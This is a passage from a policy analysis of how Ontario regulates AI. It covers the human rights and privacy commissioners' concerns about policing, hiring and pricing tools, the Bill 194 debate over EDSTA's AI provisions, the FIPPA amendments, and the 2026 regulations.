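The OHRC is particularly worried about software that predicts where crime will occur. It argues that crime data comes from historically discriminatory policing, so predictions based on it lead police to send more officers to neighbourhoods they already watch too closely. Those officers then record more offences there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. According to the letter, some American police departments cancelled their contracts for such software because its methods were flawed or it was unreliable.

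The OHRC's concerns about facial recognition include bias in the technology and the contents of police databases. If police have arrested members of one community more often, the mugshot database contains more of their faces, and they are more likely to be falsely matched even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The OHRC asked the province to make police use of AI a priority for regulation. Lindsay and Thomas object that EDSTA instead makes exceptions for AI in the criminal justice system, which could leave some of the riskiest systems effectively unregulated.

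### Hiring

Both bodies commented in February 2024 on Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, which requires employers to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They considered disclosure a good first step but far from enough.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission pointed out that an employer could put the same vague sentence about AI in every job posting. It wanted employers to disclose when and why they use AI and what data on personal characteristics it uses. It also wanted them to test their tools before use, publish the results, and suspend any tool that breaks the law. It wanted the rules to cover advertising too, because someone who never sees a job posting cannot apply. One of its American examples illustrates how to test for bias. An employer's software allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the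 same applications reached the interview stage when submitted with different birth dates.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Schedule 2 of Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, 2023* (2024) focused on a larger gap in the law, the lack of statutory privacy protection for about 7.5 million provincially regulated workers in Ontario. Commissioner Kosseim called for a privacy law that would let employers collect only the information they need to manage the employment relationship, give workers a way to challenge automated decisions, and ban some uses of AI. She wanted protection to last until the end of employment, since employers also use AI to predict workers' productivity, stress and emotional state.

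### Surveillance pricing

In autumn 2026, the OHRC addressed surveillance pricing in retail, the use of personal data to set a different price for each customer. Dynamic pricing, by contrast, follows market demand. Dino (2026) reported in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code* that the OHRC warned a retailer could break the Code without intending to discriminate. The OHRC's examples included a woman who pays more than men for a late-night ride and a person with a mobility disability who pays more for food delivery.

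These examples are hypothetical, and real ones would be hard to find because customers rarely see what other people pay. The OHRC could overcome this in an inquiry by requesting the company's pricing records.

The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is mostly responsible for privacy in retail. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that companies need meaningful consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Karadeglija's *Privacy commissioner calls for transparency on surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that he plans to issue formal guidance. Consent would not prevent the discrimination that concerns the OHRC, because a customer can agree to share data and still pay a discriminatory price.

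### Testing for bias without collecting too much

The hypothetical city could discover that its software rejected 30% of the women only if it knew which applicants were women. It would have the same problem with race and disability, which many application forms do not ask about. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission do not explain how an institution can correct bias in its data while limiting its use of personal information.

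In their impact assessment, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission say more directly that an organization cannot defend itself by arguing that privacy law kept it from discovering discrimination. They say an organization that lacks the data to test a high-risk system is in a "precarious position" and should consider collecting the data in future. In Part B, they also ask whether the organization has complied with all privacy legislation. The organization must therefore satisfy both human rights and privacy law, and it might try to do so in three ways.

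It could estimate applicants' race from their names or postal codes. The assessment invites teams to look for such indirect methods and consider their accuracy. But in its hiring submission, the Ontario Human Rights Commission objected to employers inferring characteristics that applicants had not disclosed. An audit is less harmful than a hiring decision, but it would still involve guessing people's race without asking them.

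Synthetic data, which the Joint Principles recommend, is only a partial solution. Checking that it represents every group fairly requires comparing it with real demographic data.

The last option is to ask people directly. The Ontario Human Rights Commission supports collecting data to identify systemic discrimination, and complained in its Bill 194 letter that Ontario schools collect too little. In the same letter, it criticized American schools for using race and disability to predict students' performance. An institution could address both concerns by using the data to test a system but never to score anyone.

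It is less certain that FIPPA allows this, because the data would have to pass the strict necessity test that the IPC applied to McMaster. An institution has a good argument that it cannot meet its duties under the Code without the data, but the IPC could reply that a voluntary survey of a sample would be enough. The assessment also encourages teams to test for discrimination on several grounds at once, which is harder because the groups can be very small. Among 200 applicants, there might be only two Black women with a hearing disability. They would be easy to identify, and two results would show almost nothing about bias.

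The two bodies' guidance is therefore not enough for an institution that wants to comply with both laws. The IPC could fix much of this by stating when bias testing justifies collecting such data. It might require institutions to make answers voluntary, store them apart from application files, and delete them after the audit. Without such a statement, a cautious privacy officer may refuse to collect the data, which would leave the system in category IV.

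## Independent oversight and rules in statute: the dispute over Bill 194

The two commissions had a chance to get their principles into law in 2024, when the Legislature was considering Bill 194. Both asked for clear rules on AI in the bill itself, and the IPC also wanted enforcement independent of the government. They got almost nothing on AI, although a separate part of the bill gave the IPC new privacy powers.

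### How EDSTA's AI sections work

Sections 5 to 8 of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) deal with AI. Under section 5, a public body must tell the public about its use of an AI system, keep an accountability framework, and take steps to manage the risks. It must also follow any other requirements in the regulations and avoid any use that they prohibit. Section 6 also requires the public body to have an individual oversee the system.

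These duties apply only to bodies that cabinet names in a regulation, and only in the circumstances the regulation describes. Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The hospital would have no duties under section 5, however dangerous the software, until cabinet made a regulation covering hospitals and this kind of software. Cabinet would also have to decide what the hospital must publish, what its framework must contain and which risks it must manage.

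Cabinet has no deadline for making these regulations, and it can exempt bodies from the disclosure rules. The minister can set technical standards for AI by regulation. The minister can also issue binding directives on cyber security and children's technology without going through the formal process for regulations, but has no such power for AI.

It is unclear whether cabinet has proclaimed sections 5 to 8. The consolidated Act dates from January 29, 2025, but some sections may not have taken effect then. So far the answer makes no practical difference, because the sections bind nobody without a regulation.

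Even with regulations in place, the Act would do little for a person harmed by an AI system. Under section 12, it creates no private law duty of care, so a breach of the Act would not be enough to sue a ministry for negligence. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of a decision. If a ministry cut off someone's benefits using a system that the regulations banned, the decision would stand unless the person had another legal ground to challenge it.

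Under section 14, other laws prevail over EDSTA if they conflict, so weaker AI rules made under EDSTA cannot override the Code or FIPPA. But a welfare regulation requiring a fraud-scoring tool would also prevail over an EDSTA regulation banning that tool. EDSTA creates no offence, fine or regulator.

### The IPC's argument

In June 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) argued for changing the bill. The IPC began with the preamble, which mentioned privacy and independent oversight. Because a preamble does not have the force of law and courts may interpret preambles inconsistently, the IPC wanted a purpose clause in the Act itself. Its concern was justified, because the preamble belonged to Bill 194 as a whole and the consolidated text of EDSTA has no preamble. A purpose clause would have helped courts interpret vague regulations,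 but it would not have specified what a hospital must do.

The IPC also argued that the most important rules belong in a statute. It accepted that AI changes quickly and that cabinet needs to be able to update technical requirements, but it objected to leaving "values-based rules" to regulations, which cabinet can make or repeal without a vote in the Legislature. It warned that the federal government had tried a similar approach in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and had to change course after heavy criticism.

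Finally, the IPC objected to what it called a "self-governing model", in which the government writes the rules for public institutions and alone checks that they comply. A ministry that has spent millions on a benefits system has a reason not to examine it closely for problems.

These were the recommendations most relevant to AI, with the IPC's numbering:

- a purpose clause covering privacy, transparency, responsible AI and independent review (1)
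- a clause acknowledging the IPC's oversight role (2)
- public consultation before new regulations, and consultation with the IPC on rules that may affect privacy or access to information (3 and 4)
- publication of the minister's directives (5)
- confidentiality for whistleblowers, and a fine of up to $5,000 for retaliating against them (6)
- principles for AI in the statute (10)
- stricter oversight of riskier systems (11)
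- a list of banned uses (12)

The principles in recommendation 10 have the same six headings as the Joint Principles of 2026. The IPC modelled its banned uses on the European Union's AI Act. Its examples included harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and using personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

Recommendation 2 would have achieved less than the IPC implied. The IPC's draft clause would have given the IPC only the powers "currently established" by privacy and other laws, which would not have helped with hospital software that simply ranked patients badly. The IPC wanted an independent body that could enforce all six principles, but it did not draft a clause to create one.

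In *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Kosseim urged legislators to focus on four of the AI recommendations: the purpose clause, the IPC's role, the principles and the banned uses. She said the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Bar Association agreed that the guardrails should be in the statute.

### What the OHRC asked for

The Ontario Human Rights Commission supported putting the six principles in the Act, but its main complaint was that the bill did not mention human rights. It wanted the preamble to refer to the Code and the Charter, and pointed out that Ontario's police services statute already had a similar principle. It also wanted the risk management steps under section 5 to include a human rights impact assessment, which would have made a voluntary exercise a legal duty, at least for the bodies covered by regulation.

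The OHRC asked for strong explainability rules that institutions would have to meet before using a system. Staff would need enough information to review the system's output or do the task by hand. People would be able to find out how the system had used their data, and institutions would have to keep records long enough for them to do so. The OHRC noted that people have a year to apply to the Human Rights Tribunal, so deleting the records after six months could destroy evidence they need.

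It also wanted the Act to state what the government would do if a public body kept using an unreliable, unsafe or unlawful system. The government might order a pause, for example, or impose stricter conditions. This is in tension with the IPC's argument that the government should not police itself. A power to pause systems would be useful, but a minister might be reluctant to use it against a colleague's ministry.

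Chief Commissioner DeGuire of the Ontario Human Rights Commission repeated these requests in the *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024) and called for a "no-go" zone for some uses of AI. She also wanted the government to add policing and social assistance to its priority sectors, which were schools, children's aid societies and hospitals. The Act already allows cabinet to regulate AI in policing and social assistance, because its definition of a public sector entity includes ministries and municipal bodies such as police service boards. Sections 5 to 8 contain no exception for criminal justice, but cabinet could leave the police out by not naming them.

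### The government's case for flexibility

Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for the bill, defended it at the hearing on November 14, 2024 (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP054*, 2024). He argued that AI and cyber attacks evolve so rapidly that "we have to be nimble and agile", and that regulations allowed this. He promised to post proposed regulations on the province's public registry and to involve the IPC. He also said that, as minister, he would answer to the Legislature.

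McCarthy also said that the bill already included principles such as "no AI in secret". This was an overstatement, since under EDSTA a public body has to disclose its use of AI only if a regulation requires it.

Kosseim largely agreed with him that flexibility was needed. She told the same committee that regulations "play an important role for an agile, iterative regulatory regime", and in her written submission she left the details of testing standards to regulations. They disagreed mainly about whether general principles would slow the government down. That seems unlikely, because a rule that AI must be safe and reliable does not go out of date when a new kind of model appears.

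The committee voted on amendments a week later, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024). Chris Glover, a member of the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), proposed many of the IPC's recommendations as amendments. The government majority defeated every opposition amendment that came to a vote, usually by six votes to one. Nobody could reword an amendment during the meeting because the House had set a deadline for filing them.

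That deadline mattered for the banned uses. Glover's list included "automated decision making" of any kind, which went well beyond what the IPC had asked for. Taken literally, the ban might have stopped a ministry from using a spam filter. Brian Riddell, who gave most of the government's reasons, called the list over-restrictive. He was right about automated decision making, but his objection is much weaker against a ban on scraping images of people's faces from the internet.

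Riddell opposed publishing the minister's directives because they could reveal security weaknesses to attackers. This was a reasonable concern for cyber security, and the IPC's draft had no exception for sensitive directives. He made the same argument against publishing the results of compliance assessments for AI systems. That argument is less convincing for the assessments, because the regulations can exempt information from publication.

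Riddell said the Public Service of Ontario Act already protected whistleblowers. That Act covers provincial public servants but not municipal clerks or school board employees, who may also discover that an AI system is breaking the rules.

Will Bouma, another government member, argued that powers over the bill should stay with elected politicians. He suggested that the Commissioner should resign and run for office if she wanted those powers. But the Legislature had long given the IPC power to make binding orders under FIPPA, and Bill 194 was about to widen that power.

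Brian Saunderson answered the human rights argument by citing the Code's primacy, and he was right that a statement of principles in EDSTA could not stop a future Legislature from overriding the Code. But the Code does not require a ministry to test its software before launch, explain the results or publish anything about it, so a person may never find out that they have grounds for a claim.

Only two amendments passed, both from the government. One updated the minister's title and the other excluded the Legislative Assembly from the Act. The committee chair did not allow a vote on an NDP amendment that would have added human rights to the preamble. The rules allowed such a change only if other amendments to the bill had made it necessary, and the amendments that would have done so had failed.

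| Request | Who asked | EDSTA as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | IPC | None |
| Acknowledge the IPC's role | IPC | No mention of the IPC |
| Consultation on regulations | IPC | No duty to consult the public or the IPC |
| Published directives | IPC | No duty to publish, and no power to issue directives on AI |
| Whistleblower protection | IPC | None |
| Six principles | Both | None; some related duties, if regulations apply them |
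| Risk tiers | IPC | None; regulations may set risk management steps |
| Banned uses | Both | No list; regulations may ban uses |
| References to the Code | OHRC | None |
| Explainability | OHRC | No explicit duty; regulations may require disclosure |
| Power to halt unlawful systems | OHRC | No specific power, apart from bans by regulation |
| Policing and social assistance | OHRC | Not named; regulations may cover them |

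### What the IPC gained under FIPPA

The IPC got more of what it wanted from Schedule 2 of the bill, which amended FIPPA. Provincial institutions must now prepare a privacy impact assessment before they collect personal information, unless the regulations provide otherwise, and the IPC can ask for a copy. They must also report to the IPC any privacy breach that creates a real risk of significant harm. The IPC had called these changes long overdue.

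The rules for assessments have loopholes. An institution may collect the information before reducing the risks if it cannot reduce them first. The IPC wanted to allow this only when the risks were low. An institution also has to update its assessment only if it significantly changes the purpose for which it uses or discloses the information, so a ministry could give hundreds more employees access to an AI system's predictions for the same purpose without reassessing the risks. The committee rejected amendments on both points, and Riddell gave no reasons.

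Bill 194 did not add the data minimization rule that Kosseim had requested, and nobody on the committee moved it as an amendment to FIPPA. The rule would have barred institutions from collecting, using or disclosing personal information if other information would do, and from using more of it than was reasonably necessary. FIPPA already had a necessity test for collecting information, but the proposed rule also covered use, which would have made it especially helpful for AI. A ministry that wanted to train a model on its old welfare files would have had to consider whether it needed all of them, or whether data without names would be enough.

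The IPC also asked, without success, that anyone with reasonable grounds be able to complain about any violation of FIPPA's privacy rules. Bill 194 instead gave people an explicit right to complain to the IPC if an institution notified them of a privacy breach. *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024) reported Kosseim's criticism that people still had no clear way to complain about the over-collection or misuse of their information, including through AI. They can write to the IPC to ask for a review, but they have no right to one.

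Two other failed amendments would have helped the IPC deal with AI vendors. One would have directly prohibited companies that received personal information from an institution from using it for unrelated purposes. This might have stopped Respondus from using McMaster students' exam recordings to improve its product, even if its contract allowed it. The other would have let the IPC demand relevant records that an institution did not control, such as a vendor's own test results. Bill 194 did amend FIPPA to give whistleblowers a confidential way to contact the IPC, but the committee rejected a ban on retaliating against them.

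These gaps are in FIPPA as Bill 194 amended it. The Legislature amended FIPPA again in the April 2026 budget statute, so anyone planning a complaint should check the current Act.

### The regulations so far

Cabinet and the minister have started to use EDSTA, but not for AI. The government filed two regulations on March 23, 2026, which took effect on July 1. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted at the time of filing that there was still no regulation on AI.

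Ontario Regulation 51/26 requires many hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents to the ministry within 72 hours of confirming them. Ontario Regulation 52/26 applies only to school boards. When they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider, they must notify a parent or guardian if the student is under 16, or the student if they are 16 or 17.

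The second regulation will sometimes apply to AI. If a school board gives students' information to the maker of a tutoring chatbot, the board has to notify their families. The board does not have to tell them how often the chatbot is wrong, or test whether the chatbot works equally well for students with disabilities.

In July 2026, the Government of Ontario's web page on the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* listed only these two regulations. If McCarthy's promise still holds, a draft regulation on AI should appear on the public registry before it takes effect.

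Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, told a cyber security conference in spring 2026 that EDSTA was "no more than an empty shell". *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reported that he also called the law a "highly laudable effort", but said the key protections would have to come from regulations or standards. "Empty shell" was accurate for AI but too harsh for the Act as a whole, since the government had already filed the two regulations.

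Parsons advised organizations to follow the Joint Principles and similar guidance until there are detailed rules. Ministries and provincial agencies must also follow the OPS AI Directive, but neither that directive nor any regulation under EDSTA governs how municipalities, school boards and universities use AI.
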